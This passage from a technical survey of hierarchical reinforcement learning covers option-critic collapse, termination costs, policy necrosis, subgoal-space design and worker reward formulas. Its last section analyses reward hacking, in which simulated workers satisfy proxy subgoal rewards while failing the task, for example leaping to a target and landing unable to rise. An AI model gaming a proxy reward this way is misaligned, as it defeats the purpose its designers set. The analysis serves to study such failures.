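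A useful check before training a manager is to run a randomly acting agent with and without the options and count how many different states it reaches in the same number of primitive moves. Allowing the same number of decisions instead would favour the options, as the four-state ring shows. If the agent reaches fewer states with the options, the options are likely to slow the search for the first reward.

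## Learning options from the task's reward, and how they collapse

Most of the discovery methods in the previous section first choose an option and then train it on a reward of its own. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) dropped both steps in *The Option-Critic Architecture*. Their agent starts with a fixed number of untrained options and adjusts the options' policies and termination functions to increase the task's return. The designer only has to choose the number of options. But options trained this way tend to get shorter until each one lasts a single step.

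### The two gradients

Option-critic assumes that every option can start in every state. The manager picks an option o, the option's policy π_o(a | s) picks actions, and on arriving in each new state s′ the option ends with probability β_o(s′). Three values describe this process:

Q(s, o) = Σ π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

Q(s, o, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ U(o, s′) ]

U(o, s′) = (1 − β_o(s′)) Q(s′, o) + β_o(s′) V(s′)

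The sum runs over actions, and E is the average over possible next states. U is the value of arriving in s′ with option o still running. The option then either continues, which is worth Q(s′, o), or ends and the manager chooses again, which is worth V(s′).

A small change to an option's policy affects Q(s, o) in two ways. It changes the action probabilities in s, and it changes what happens from s′ onwards. The second effect has the same form as the first, one step later, so expanding it repeatedly leaves a sum over all the states and options the agent passes through:

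∇J = Σ μ(s, o) Σ ∇π_o(a | s) Q(s, o, a)

Here J is the expected return and μ(s, o) is how often the agent is in state s while running option o, with later visits discounted. Each option therefore learns to favour actions that are good for the whole task, including the reward received under other options after it ends.

The termination function appears only in U. The derivative of U with respect to β_o(s′) is V(s′) − Q(s′, o), and the same expansion gives

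∇J = −Σ μ(s′, o) ∇β_o(s′) A(s′, o), where A(s′, o) = Q(s′, o) − V(s′)

A is the advantage of continuing the current option over choosing again. The probability of termination falls when A is positive and rises when it is negative. This is a gradual, learned version of the interruption rule that Sutton and colleagues apply to fixed options.

Neither formula helps an agent find its first sparse reward. If every value estimate is zero, both gradients are zero too.

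Bacon and colleagues tested option-critic on the four-room grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal. They moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic recovered faster on average than two flat agents over 350 runs. The options tended to end near doorways, although nobody had marked these as subgoals. On Atari, an agent with eight options beat the original DQN in three of four games.

### Why options shrink to one step

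Suppose two options are worth 0.8 and 0.6 in some state. A manager that always picks the best option would get 0.8 by choosing again, so V is 0.8. The advantage of continuing is 0 for the better option and −0.2 for the other. V is the maximum over all the options, including the running one, so no option can have a positive advantage, and the updates can raise a termination probability but never lower it.

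If the agent is running the best option but its estimates rank another one higher in the current state, the best option becomes more likely to end in that state, and later updates don't undo the change. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Termination Critic* that another option often looks better during training, sometimes just because of noise.

This argument has two exceptions. The first is when the manager sometimes explores. *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes the advantage as relative to the expected value of a newly selected option, which can be lower than the maximum. If the manager picks at random 10% of the time, V in the example is 0.79, so the better option has an advantage of 0.01. The second is when an option can run in a state but can't start there. If the option worth 0.8 couldn't restart, choosing again would be worth only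 0.6, so continuing would have an advantage of 0.2.

Bacon and colleagues acknowledge that the termination gradient tends to shrink options, and say this is expected because single actions are enough to solve any MDP. An agent that maximizes return therefore has no reason to keep its options long. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to the advantage to counteract this shrinking.

### One option that takes over

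The opposite collapse leaves the agent with one option that runs all the time. Basic option-critic updates only the running option's policy. If one option happens to reach the goal first, its value rises and the manager picks it more often. It then gets most of the training, and the others fall further behind. Any pressure to keep options long makes this worse, because the leading option may stop terminating.

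Both collapses remove the agent's hierarchy. When every option lasts one step, a manager chooses among several flat policies at every step. If one option runs permanently, the agent has a single flat policy and some unused parameters.

### Charging for each switch

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, charge the agent a deliberation cost η whenever an option ends. The justification is that choosing an option takes computation, while following one is cheap. The termination gradient becomes

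∇J = −Σ μ(s′, o) ∇β_o(s′) [ A(s′, o) + η ]

*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) interprets the cost as a margin, meaning how much better another option has to be before it should replace the current one. With η = 0.01, an option 0.005 worse than the best becomes less likely to end, and one 0.02 worse becomes more likely to end.

Without the cost, options in the Atari experiments quickly reached a 100% probability of terminating. With it, the options in the maze-like game *Amidar* lasted longer and ended mainly at intersections. The simpler version, which counts only the immediate cost of a switch, improved scores in all four games at η = 0.02. In *Hero*, for example, the score rose from 2,625 to 20,100. The version that also counts future switching costs gave erratic results, with *Hero* scores of 0 at η = 0.005 and 13,835 at η = 0.01.

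The right margin depends on the scale of the values, which makes it hard to choose when rewards are sparse. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1, γ is 0.99, and the values leave out the switching cost. At 40 steps from the goal, a margin of η = 0.01 allows for an option that takes about 1.5 steps longer than the best one. At 200 steps, it allows for nearly 8 extra steps. Beyond about 460 steps, even the best option has a value below 0.01, so an option that never reaches the goal still becomes less likely to end. The same is true everywhere before the first success, when all the values are zero. A fixed margin can therefore cause the second collapse while preventing the first.

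Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on the state. The target for this cost is the gap between the running option and the best alternative, or zero if an alternative is at least as good:

max { 0, Q(s, o) − max Q(s, o′) }, with o′ ≠ o

In the earlier example, the option worth 0.8 gets a cost of 0.2, so its termination probability falls. The option worth 0.6 gets no cost, so its termination probability still rises. The agent has to learn the cost from this target, because a cost trained to maximise the return would go to zero.

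Ammoura and colleagues compared the methods in the four-room grid with ten seeds, meaning ten training runs with different random numbers. All the agents reached the goal in every test episode:

| Method | Steps to goal | Steps per option | Terminations | Changes of option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cost | 26.6 | 1.5 | 17.1 | 7.4 |
| Fixed cost, η = 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Flexible cost | 68.7 | 27.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
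| Opportunity cost | 19.1 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 5.0 |

The flexible cost, from a 2025 method, is a penalty that depends on how long the option has lasted. It produced by far the longest options, but its agent took more than twice as long to reach the goal as the agent with no cost, so longer options are not better in themselves.

### Changing where options end or start

Harutyunyan and colleagues take the task's reward out of the termination function altogether. Their termination critic still trains the options' policies on the reward, but it trains each termination function to make the option's final state predictable. It minimises the entropy

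H(X | o) = −Σ P(x | o) log P(x | o)

where P(x | o) is the probability that option o ends in state x, averaged over the states in which it starts. An option that is equally likely to end in any of four cells has an entropy of log 4, about 1.39. One that always ends in the same doorway has an entropy of 0.

In *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020), the agent learns a model of where each option ends, using updates much like those for Q-values. It then raises the termination probability in likely final states and lowers it elsewhere. This objective doesn't depend on state values, which makes the options robust to the reward structure, according to the paper. The noise that shrinks option-critic's options therefore has no direct effect on termination.

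But always ending in the same state minimises the entropy, whether or not that state is useful, and in practice the method favours the states where the option already ends most often. An option that never ends is also a trivial solution, because it has no final states to penalise. Harutyunyan and colleagues report that their algorithm didn't collapse in this way, but they leave open how to rule it out in general.

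*Options of Interest* (Khetarpal, Klissarov and colleagues, 2020) gives each option a learned interest function in place of an initiation set that includes every state, which lets options specialise in different regions. This targets the takeover by one option more directly than it targets the shrinking. It could also reduce the shrinking if it keeps a running option from restarting in the current state, as in the second exception above.

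### Detecting a collapse

The return can look healthy during either collapse, so the agent's logs need to track the options separately:

- Mean option length, in primitive steps. A value near 1 indicates the first collapse, and a value near the length of the episode suggests the second.
- The share of time each option runs. If one of eight options runs 98% of the time, the other seven contribute little.
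- The number of terminations and the number of changes of option. An option can end and the manager can pick it again immediately.

The last distinction changes the interpretation of Ammoura and colleagues' results. The agent with no cost ended an option 17.1 times per episode but switched to a different one only 7.4 times. Dividing its steps to the goal by the number of uninterrupted stretches with one option gives about 3.2 steps per stretch. The opportunity-cost agent ended its options less often, but it also stayed with the same option for about 3.2 steps at a time.

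An agent can score well on all three measures even if long options didn't help it. A direct test is to compare it with a second agent trained with options that all end after one step.

### Testing options with no duration

In the preprint *When Do Options Help?* (September 2026), Liu and Jing ran this test on option-critic's best-known result, that agents in the four-room grid do better with more options. They trained agents with one, two, four and eight options for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. The grid had 103 possible starting cells and five versions of the dynamics, from fully predictable moves to a 50% chance of a random jump. They used the same 350 random seeds in every condition and compared the results seed by seed.

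An agent that explores a lot takes more steps during training even if it has learned a good policy. Liu and Jing therefore froze each trained agent, turned off exploration inside the options, and kept the manager's 10% rate of random choices. They then calculated the expected number of steps to the goal exactly from the known dynamics, so the comparison didn't depend on chance in test episodes.

With a reward of −1 per step, averaged over the five versions, the results were as follows:

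| Number of options | Learned termination | Termination at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962 | 963 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 |

Options with no duration gave the same improvement as options with learned termination, as the differences between them were too small to distinguish from chance. Long options therefore can't explain the gain.

With the sparse reward of 1 at the goal, Liu and Jing compared termination rules over the last 100 training episodes. Learned termination reduced the number of steps by 12% to 24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11% to 37% with eight.

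Their theoretical explanation starts from the rule that termination moves towards when it is trained on return, which is to continue an option only if it is worth strictly more than choosing again. If the manager and the termination function use the same values, this rule ends every option at every step, for the reason given above. If the manager adds an exploration bonus and the termination function doesn't, the rule can block exploration.

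In Liu and Jing's example, one option gives a reward of 1 three times out of four and the other always gives 0.5. There is a 1-in-16 chance that the better option gives no reward on its first two tries. When the manager would later switch back to it, the termination function compares the estimates of 0 and 0.5 and keeps the worse option running. The agent then never collects the experience that would correct the mistake, and loses an average of 0.25 per step for as long as it runs. If options ended at every step, the expected total loss would grow only logarithmically. Liu and Jing also give a case in which blocking exploration helps, because the agent is already using the best option.

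### Policy necrosis

Liu and Jing attribute the gain from extra options to what they call policy necrosis, where an option's policy gets stuck on a wrong action in some states and stops learning.

The cause is how the options choose actions. Their policies use a softmax, which gives each action a probability proportional to exp(w/τ), where w is a learned preference and τ is the temperature. Bacon and colleagues set τ to 0.001 in this grid. With a learning rate of 0.25, this multiplies each advantage by 250 before it affects the probabilities. If four actions start equally likely, one update with an advantage of 0.032 raises the chosen action's probability to about 99.9%. The option then almost never tries the alternatives, and further updates to the chosen action have almost no effect. With a sparse reward, the value estimate behind that first advantage contains little information, so the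 action the option settles on is close to arbitrary.

To test this, Liu and Jing trained sparse-reward agents for 500 episodes and made two exact copies of each. One copy continued as before, while the other took a random action 10% of the time inside its options. After another 500 episodes, they evaluated both without these random actions:

| Number of options | No exploration inside options | 10% random actions in training |
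|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 |

Adding exploration inside the option improved the one-option agent on all 350 seeds and made it about as good as the agent with eight options and no exploration inside them. An agent with one option is effectively flat, so this change removed the apparent need for a hierarchy. With eight options, the added exploration made the results slightly worse.

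Extra options had been compensating for the stuck policies. In the version with a 50% chance of a random jump and a penalty per step, a typical option was stuck on a wrong action in about 59% of states, however many options the agent had. But the options got stuck in different states, so the share of states in which every option failed fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. If the options had failed independently, the share would have fallen to 1.5%. With eight options, however, the manager still preferred a stuck option over a working one in 43% of states. Interest functions may help with this, since they affect which option runs where.

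### How far the result extends

The temperature of 0.001 is extreme, but the original experiment used it, so it is the right setting for explaining that result. Liu and Jing also tested neural networks in two continuous versions of the same floor plan. In one version, which used a temperature of 0.5, the single-option agent still averaged 970 steps without added exploration. A bonus for random actions reduced this to 156. With that bonus, adding options made performance steadily worse in both versions.

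The evidence still comes from one small floor plan. Episodes could start in any cell, including those next to the goal, so finding the first reward was fairly easy, and the experiments don't test whether long options help an agent reach a distant reward for the first time. It's also unclear how much the explanation accounts for option-critic's performance on Atari, where Bacon and colleagues had noticed their options becoming deterministic and added a penalty to keep them random. The test for stuck states requires knowing the optimal actions, which is rarely possible in large environments.

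The proof covers only termination functions trained to maximise the task's return. Deliberation costs and the termination critic change that objective, and Liu and Jing leave open whether either can be shown to help. The proof also assumes that the manager can choose the option that is already running, which may not hold when an agent learns where its options can start.

The opportunity-cost results need a further check. Ammoura and colleagues used a temperature of 0.01 with the same learning rate of 0.25, which multiplies advantages by 25. Some differences between their methods might therefore disappear if all the agents explored inside their options.

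### Options with relabelled goals

Romio, da Silva and colleagues (2026) address the lack of a learning signal before the first success in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*. They start from MOC, a version of option-critic that updates all relevant options after each step, weighting each update by how likely that option was to be active. This counteracts the tendency for one option to take over. They add hindsight experience replay (HER), which relabels a failed attempt as if the goal had been a state the agent reached.

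They tested this on a simulated robot arm. The reward is 0 when the gripper or the object is within 5 cm of the goal, and −1 otherwise. The success rates with four options were:

| Method | Reach | Push | Slide | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 0% | 11% | 35% | 7% |
| MOC with HER | 100% | 11% | 24% | 13% |
| MOC with 2HER | not applicable | 90% | 76% | 42% |

HER was enough when the arm only had to reach a point, but it helped little with pushing a box. If the arm never touches the box, it can't learn how to move it from where the box ends up. 2HER also relabels attempts as if the box had been where the gripper went, and adds a reward for having the gripper at the box. That reward relies on the designer knowing that the arm has to get to the box first. The task was also easier because the box started in the same place in every episode of a training run.

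By the end of training, the 2HER agents used their most common option 54% to 83% of the time, depending on the task. Agents that combined 2HER with interest functions split their time more evenly, using the top option 41% to 44% of the time, but had a lower average success rate (55% against 69%). An uneven split alone therefore does not show that the options have collapsed.

MOC with 2HER averaged 68%, 69% and 68% with two, four and eight options, so the number of options made almost no difference. The comparison also lacks a flat agent with the same relabelling and reward for reaching the box. Relabelling made these tasks learnable for an agent with options, but the options may not have been necessary.

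## Choosing the space in which subgoals are stated

A manager that sets subgoals chooses from a subgoal space, which is usually continuous, rather than from a finite set of options. Someone has to decide what a point in that space describes, and this decision determines which behaviours the manager can specify, how many possibilities it has to search, and which parts of the state the worker can ignore.

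### An ant on its back

Suppose the maze ant's subgoals are x,y coordinates. An ant that tumbles to the right spot and lies there on its back has reached its subgoal, because the subgoal leaves out posture. The manager may observe that the ant is on its back, but it can't set a subgoal of getting up. If each subgoal had a 2% chance of leaving the ant on its back, and the ant could never right itself, it would get through 48 subgoals only 38% of the time.

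Adding all eight joint angles to the subgoal causes the opposite problem. Suppose the ant is 1 unit from its target position and each joint is 0.5 radians from its target angle. The straight-line distance to the subgoal is √(1² + 8 × 0.5²), or about 1.73. Walking to the target position without correcting the joint angles reduces this to 1.41, while correcting the angles without walking reduces it to 1. A worker rewarded for reducing the distance therefore gains more from adjusting its joints than from walking. A better choice for the maze would be x, y and one number for the tilt of the ant's body.

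The right coordinates also depend on the task. *Hierarchical Skills for Efficient Exploration* (2021) reports tests of several hand-picked feature sets on simulated walking robots, and the best set differed significantly from task to task.

Using full states as subgoals avoids choosing a separate subgoal space and loses no information, but it scales badly. For example, if the agent observes images, the manager has to produce a target image for the worker.

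### One useless number

Adding even one unnecessary coordinate to the subgoal space can badly impair learning. In *Hierarchical Policy Learning is Sensitive to Goal Space Design*, Dwiel, Candadai and colleagues (2019) started from a subgoal space known to work, the x, y and z coordinates of a simulated robot arm's target, and changed it in controlled ways. They tested a two-level agent (HAC) and a one-level agent that pursued the task's goal directly, both with relabelled goals.

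Rotating the axes by 45 degrees made no difference to either agent. A little random noise slowed the one-level agent but had a negligible effect on the two-level one. Adding a fourth coordinate that was always zero did not affect the one-level agent's learning, but the two-level agent had still not converged on the reaching task after 100 epochs. Without that coordinate, it had converged after 10.

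Dwiel and colleagues think the manager had difficulty learning that only a small part of its enlarged subgoal space was valid. The worker cannot reach a subgoal whose fourth coordinate is far from zero, and the manager has to learn this by trial and error. They tried penalising the manager for unreachable subgoals and relabelling its choices with what the worker had achieved, but neither was enough.

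These were simple arm tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. But learned subgoal spaces often contain unused coordinates, because the designer has to set the number of dimensions before knowing how many the task needs.

### Directions instead of places

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, had the agent learn its own subgoal space. Their agent, FuN, does the following at every step:

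1. A shared network turns the screen into a list of features.
2. The manager converts these features into a latent state s, a vector of learned numbers.
3. The manager's recurrent network, which has a memory, reads s and outputs a vector. The agent rescales it to length 1 to get the subgoal g, so g specifies only a direction in the latent space.
4. The agent adds up the last ten subgoals and multiplies the sum by a learned matrix, which gives 16 numbers, w.
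5. The worker computes 16 numbers for each joystick action. Multiplying them by w and adding up gives the action's score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The calculation in step 4 has no constant term, so the worker can't learn to replace the manager's input with a fixed vector. Stating subgoals as directions also lets the agent reuse behaviour, because "swim up for air" makes sense in many parts of a game, whereas an absolute target describes one place.

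The manager learns by comparing its subgoal with the direction in which the latent state moved over the next c steps:

∇g_t = A_t ∇cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t), where A_t = R_t − V_t

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, R is the return the agent received, and V is the return the manager expected. Suppose the subgoal was (1, 0) and the latent state moved in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The update turns the subgoal towards (0.6, 0.8) if the return was better than expected, and away from it if the return was worse. The manager therefore learns which directions in the latent space led to higher returns than expected, without considering individual joystick moves.

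An exact policy gradient for the manager would use the probability of ending in s_{t+c} given the subgoal. If this probability is proportional to exp(cos(s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t)), the exact gradient has the same form as the update above. This assumption is inaccurate at first, because an untrained worker's movement has little to do with the subgoal, but it becomes more accurate as the worker learns to follow directions. Like option-critic's gradients, the update can't guide the search for the first reward. FuN occasionally issues a random subgoal to help it explore.

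Vezhnevets and colleagues keep the worker's gradients out of the manager, because otherwise the subgoals would become internal signals with no particular meaning. They also treat the latent states as fixed when computing the manager's update, so that the network can't increase the cosine by changing those states instead of choosing better subgoals. The worker receives the task's own reward plus a reward for following the direction, which the next section covers.

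The manager's memory is a dilated LSTM, a recurrent network with ten groups of memory cells. One group updates at each step, in rotation, so each group updates once every ten steps. FuN passes gradients back through 400 steps, during which each group updates only 40 times. This makes it easier to preserve information for a long time.

### What FuN's results support

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and eventually scored up to 2,600. A flat agent with an ordinary LSTM needed over 300 million steps to solve the room and stayed at 400 points until about 900 million. Two of FuN's learned subgoals matched the ladder and the key, which Kulkarni and colleagues had picked by hand.

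The comparison has two weaknesses. FuN's manager used a discount of 0.999 and the flat agent used 0.99, so the manager gave much more weight to distant rewards. The plotted scores are averages of each method's five best runs by final score, so they don't show how reliably either method learns.

Results on other Atari games were mixed. FuN did much better on *Ms. Pacman*, *Amidar* and *Gravitar*, about the same on *Hero* and *Space Invaders*, and worse on *Seaquest*, *Breakout* and *Alien*. It scored more than 20 times as much as option-critic on *Asterix*, but the option-critic agent used a weaker learning algorithm.

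The ablations, which remove or replace one component at a time, are more informative about the subgoal space. Performance fell significantly when subgoals became absolute positions, when the worker's gradients trained the subgoals, or when a standard policy gradient replaced the manager's update. The agent failed completely when its manager used an ordinary LSTM instead of a dilated one. But a flat agent generally did worse with the dilated LSTM than with an ordinary one, so the longer memory doesn't explain FuN's gains by itself. Reducing the manager's horizon c from 10 to 1 hurt performance less than the other changes, which suggests that much of the benefit came from something other than long-horizon subgoals.

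### How much return a subgoal space can cost

FuN's training doesn't guarantee that its subgoals can express what the task requires. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Gu and colleagues, 2018) works out how much return an agent can lose when they can't. Later papers call its method NOR.

Let f(s) be the vector that represents state s in the subgoal space. They compare the best agent that uses this space with the best agent whose manager can order any c-step behaviour at all. In the simplest case, c = 1. Suppose that for every state and action there is a subgoal that makes the worker produce almost the same distribution of next states. "Almost" means that the probabilities of any event differ by at most ε. The loss in return is then at most

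2γ R_max ε / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward. For longer subgoals, ε becomes a weighted average over the c steps, and the bound simplifies to

2γ R_max ε / [ (1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ) ]

With γ = 0.99, c = 10 and a largest reward of 1, the bound is about 2,070 ε. In a task that gives a single reward of 1 and then ends, an agent can lose at most 1, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.0005.

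This standard is far too strict for the maze. Two behaviours that end at the same spot in different postures count as different, and x,y subgoals can't distinguish them, so ε is large. But x,y subgoals work well there because most differences in posture don't affect the reward. The bound is more useful as a guide to training, where the aim is a subgoal space that lets the manager reproduce the effects of the agent's possible behaviours.

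NOR turns this into a training objective. A second network, φ, reads the current state and the next c actions, and predicts where they will take the agent in the subgoal space. For each later state s_{t+k}, the objective is to minimise

D(f(s_{t+k}), φ) + log E[ exp(−D(f(s̃), φ)) ]

where D is a distance and E is the average over random states s̃ from the replay buffer. The first term pulls the prediction and the state the agent actually reached together. The second pushes the prediction away from states in general. If f gave every state the same vector, both terms could be zero. If the prediction is exactly right and every random state is 3 units away, the total is −3, so training favours a space that separates outcomes. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, about 91% of the weight is on the state at the end of the subgoal.

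Nachum and colleagues tested two-dimensional subgoal spaces on tasks where the ant had to navigate mazes or push blocks. Except on the easy tasks with a moving point, NOR was the only learned space that came close to hand-picked x,y coordinates. Agents using most of the alternatives, including full observations, made no progress. One alternative was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses observations and then reconstructs them, so it had to encode rapidly changing joint velocities even though they hardly mattered.

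When the ant had to push a block through the maze, the learned subgoals depended more on the block's position than on the ant's. A space learned in one maze also worked in a reflected maze and in a different pushing task. But the agents in these tests received dense distance rewards, so the results don't show that NOR can find a distant sparse reward.

### Slow features

Position changes slowly compared with joint angles, which suggests a simpler objective. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Subgoal Representations with Slow Dynamics*, proposed LESSON, which trains f to minimise

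‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+c})‖²)

The first term keeps neighbouring states close together. On its own it would give every state the same vector, so the second term penalises states c steps apart if their squared distance is less than a margin m. Without the margin, pushing states apart would dominate the objective.

Li and colleagues also proved that, for a given number of dimensions, choosing the slowest features leads to the widest exploration. Random actions are enough to cover the whole range of joint angles, but covering the range of positions takes deliberate effort. The proof assumes that all features are independent, that the worker is already optimal and that the manager chooses at random, so it is more useful for understanding the idea than for predicting results. A slow feature can also be useless as a subgoal. The time of day, for example, changes slowly,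 but the worker can't control it.

The objective has no term for states more than c steps apart, so the start and goal of the U-shaped maze can be close together in the subgoal space even though the route between them is long. Distances in this space are reliable enough to reward the worker for short trips, but a manager that used them to judge overall progress could again leave the agent pressing against the wall.

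### Distances measured in steps

Temporal-distance spaces address this by making the distance between two states' vectors match the number of steps needed to travel between them. If the ant covers one unit every ten steps, the start and goal of the maze are 16 units apart in a straight line but about 480 steps apart along the corridor.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, use such a space, which they learn from a fixed dataset. They define the value of being in state s with goal g as

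V(s, g) = −‖f(s) − f(g)‖

and train it towards −1 + γV(s′, g), which charges one unit per step until the agent arrives. They give more weight to errors where the target is higher than the estimate. The estimates therefore move towards the fastest routes in the data and away from the average route.

With a discount γ below 1, the learned distance for n steps approaches (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), so long distances become hard to tell apart. At γ = 0.99, 100 steps become a distance of 63, 400 become 98 and 480 become 99. The space also can't represent one-way transitions, because straight-line distance is the same in both directions.

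GAS replaces the learned manager with a graph. It groups states at regular temporal distances, connects nearby groups and has the worker follow the shortest path. Before building the graph, it discards states where the recorded movement differs too much from the efficient direction. On the task that depended most on combining pieces of different trajectories, GAS scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method.

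The subgoal space explains only part of this gain. An earlier method, HHILP, already used a temporal-distance space with a learned manager. In another, HIQL, the manager outputs subgoal vectors learned from the value function. Baek and colleagues use a graph because, they argue, learned managers in such methods perform poorly over long horizons. Some methods, such as FuN, also normalise subgoal vectors. This prevents the manager from outputting vectors of extreme length, but it also removes any information carried by the length.

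### When different states get the same subgoal

A subgoal space has an aliasing problem if it merges states whose differences matter for the task. For example, x,y subgoals don't distinguish an ant on its back from an upright ant at the same position. In a key-and-door task, they also don't distinguish being at the door with the key from being there without it. The manager can work around this by sending the worker to the key's location first, but it can't specify picking up the key as a subgoal.

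If the subgoal space omits posture, the worker's success rate may not reveal the problem, since reaching a subgoal on its back counts as a success. A clearer sign is that success on the next subgoal depends on something the current subgoal leaves out. One can test for this by collecting states in which the worker has just reached the same subgoal, sorting them by posture or inventory, and having the worker attempt the same next subgoal from each. If it succeeds 95% of the time when it starts upright and 5% when it starts on its back, the space needs a coordinate for posture. Giving the manager a more detailed observation won't fix this, because its subgoals still can't specify posture.

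### When old subgoals change meaning

A space that the agent learns during training can also drift. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this affects both levels. The manager's actions are points in the subgoal space, so the same action starts to lead somewhere else. The worker also gets a different reward for the same movement, because its reward is a distance in that space. Rotating the axes was harmless for Dwiel and colleagues because the rotation stayed fixed, but a 90-degree rotation halfway through training would change the meaning of nearly every subgoal in the manager's buffer.

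Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Active Hierarchical Exploration with Stable Subgoal Representation Learning*, observed this drift in a maze that the ant saw as low-resolution images. When the ant was at the start of the maze, the manager needed to choose a subgoal further up in the learned space after 250,000 training steps, but one to the right by 650,000. Drift also made their counts of how often the agent had visited each part of the space unreliable, because old visits no longer matched the current map.

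Their method, HESS, adds a penalty to a loss like LESSON's:

λ(s) ‖f(s) − f_old(s)‖

The weight λ is positive for the 30% of training examples that already fit the objective best and zero for the rest, so familiar parts of the space stay in place while newly explored parts can still change. HESS also updates the space only once every few episodes.

HESS did much better than LESSON and a flat agent on mazes and obstacle courses with a reward only at the goal. But it also uses a new exploration strategy, and removing part of it caused a large drop in success. The anchoring penalty helped mainly when the agent observed images rather than coordinates.

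HLPS, a method from Wang and colleagues, treats the network's output for a state as a noisy measurement of that state's true position in the subgoal space and combines it with measurements for similar states. This smooths the space and lets the method represent uncertainty about unexplored regions.

Drift is easy to measure by saving a few hundred varied states early in training, recomputing their vectors at regular intervals, and dividing the average change by the typical distance between states c steps apart. A ratio near 1 means that an old subgoal may now be off by about the distance the agent typically covers between manager decisions.

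### Choosing and checking a space

1. List what has to be true when the worker finishes each part of the task, such as where the ant is, whether it is upright and whether it has the key.
2. If the agent can observe these things directly, use them as the subgoal space and leave everything else out. This is the best default, but the designer should count it as supplied knowledge.
3. If the agent observes only images, learn a space. With a large existing dataset, a temporal-distance space trained in advance is a good choice, because the agent can keep it fixed. Otherwise, use NOR or slow features, with an anchoring penalty like the one in HESS.
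4. Vary each coordinate in turn and check whether the worker can change it. Remove coordinates that are constant or outside its control.
5. Check the scale. For pairs of states from the same run, compare their distance in the subgoal space with the steps the agent took between them. If small changes in posture count as much as long walks, rescale the coordinates.
6. Test for aliasing by comparing the worker's success on the next subgoal from states that share the current one.
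7. If the space is still learning, track drift on the saved states. If it stays high, update the space less often or freeze it.
8. In a simulator that provides true coordinates, train one agent with hand-picked subgoals as a reference. If it fails too, the subgoal space probably isn't the main problem.

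## Rewarding the worker, and how it satisfies the reward without serving the task

Once the agent has a subgoal space, it needs a formula that turns each subgoal into a reward for the worker. This reward is a proxy for the task's reward, and it changes each time the manager picks a new subgoal. If the manager picks one every 10 steps (c = 10), the worker pursues 50 different rewards in a 500-step episode, and usually none of them depends on the task.

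Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal test for whether a proxy can mislead. Two rewards are hackable if they rank some pair of policies, π and π′, in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In one example, a robot should earn 1 for each of three rooms it cleans. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom never ranks cleaning fewer rooms above cleaning more, but one that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

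The first proxy is safe only because the robot has just eight policies to choose from. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In a maze, a reward for walking one unit to the right meets neither condition. But the theorem shows only that the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and a learner may never find that pair. It is more useful to ask what a worker would do if it perfectly maximised each common reward formula.

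Frequently rewriting the proxy lets the manager replace a subgoal that leads nowhere, whereas a flat agent keeps training on a bad shaping reward (an extra reward meant to guide learning). But the manager evaluates its subgoals by the task's reward, so before the first success it has no signal to identify the ones the worker is exploiting.

### Five formulas and their perfect maximisers

In the table, d is the worker's distance to its subgoal before a step, and d′ is its distance afterwards. The success threshold is δ, the task's reward is R, and r is any of the other worker rewards.

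| Worker reward | Formula for each step | What a perfect maximiser may do | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success within a threshold | 0 if d′ ≤ δ, otherwise −1 | Arrive too fast | Experiments |
| | | Arrive in a posture that ruins the next subgoal | Formula only |
| Negative distance | −d′ | Stop at a wall | Experiments with flat agents and managers |
| | | Linger at the target | Formula only |
| Reduction in distance | d − d′ | Stop at a wall | Formula only |
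| Cosine with a direction | cos(s′ − s, g) | Move the right way without arriving | Formula, with weak experimental support |
| Mixture with the task's reward | R + αr | Ignore the subgoal near a known reward | Formula only |

With a threshold reward, the worker loses 1 for every step that ends more than δ from its subgoal, so it takes the fastest route. Suppose the ant can walk to its subgoal in ten steps or leap there in eight and land on its back. The leap scores −7 and the walk −9, so the worker leaps, even if the ant can't get up again. The worker also gains nothing by going past the edge of the target region. If each subgoal is 1 unit ahead and δ is 0.5, it moves half a unit per subgoal, and a 48-unit route takes 96 subgoals until the manager learns to aim further ahead.

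When the worker's reward is its negative distance from the subgoal, the best possible reward is 0, for standing exactly on the target. In Nachum and colleagues' version, the worker's stored transitions carry the same subgoal forward at each step, so its value estimates assume that the subgoal will stay in place. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, about 90% of the weight in those estimates is on steps after the tenth, when the manager will have issued a new subgoal. The worker therefore learns to brake and stay at the target, even if running through it would earn the manager more reward.

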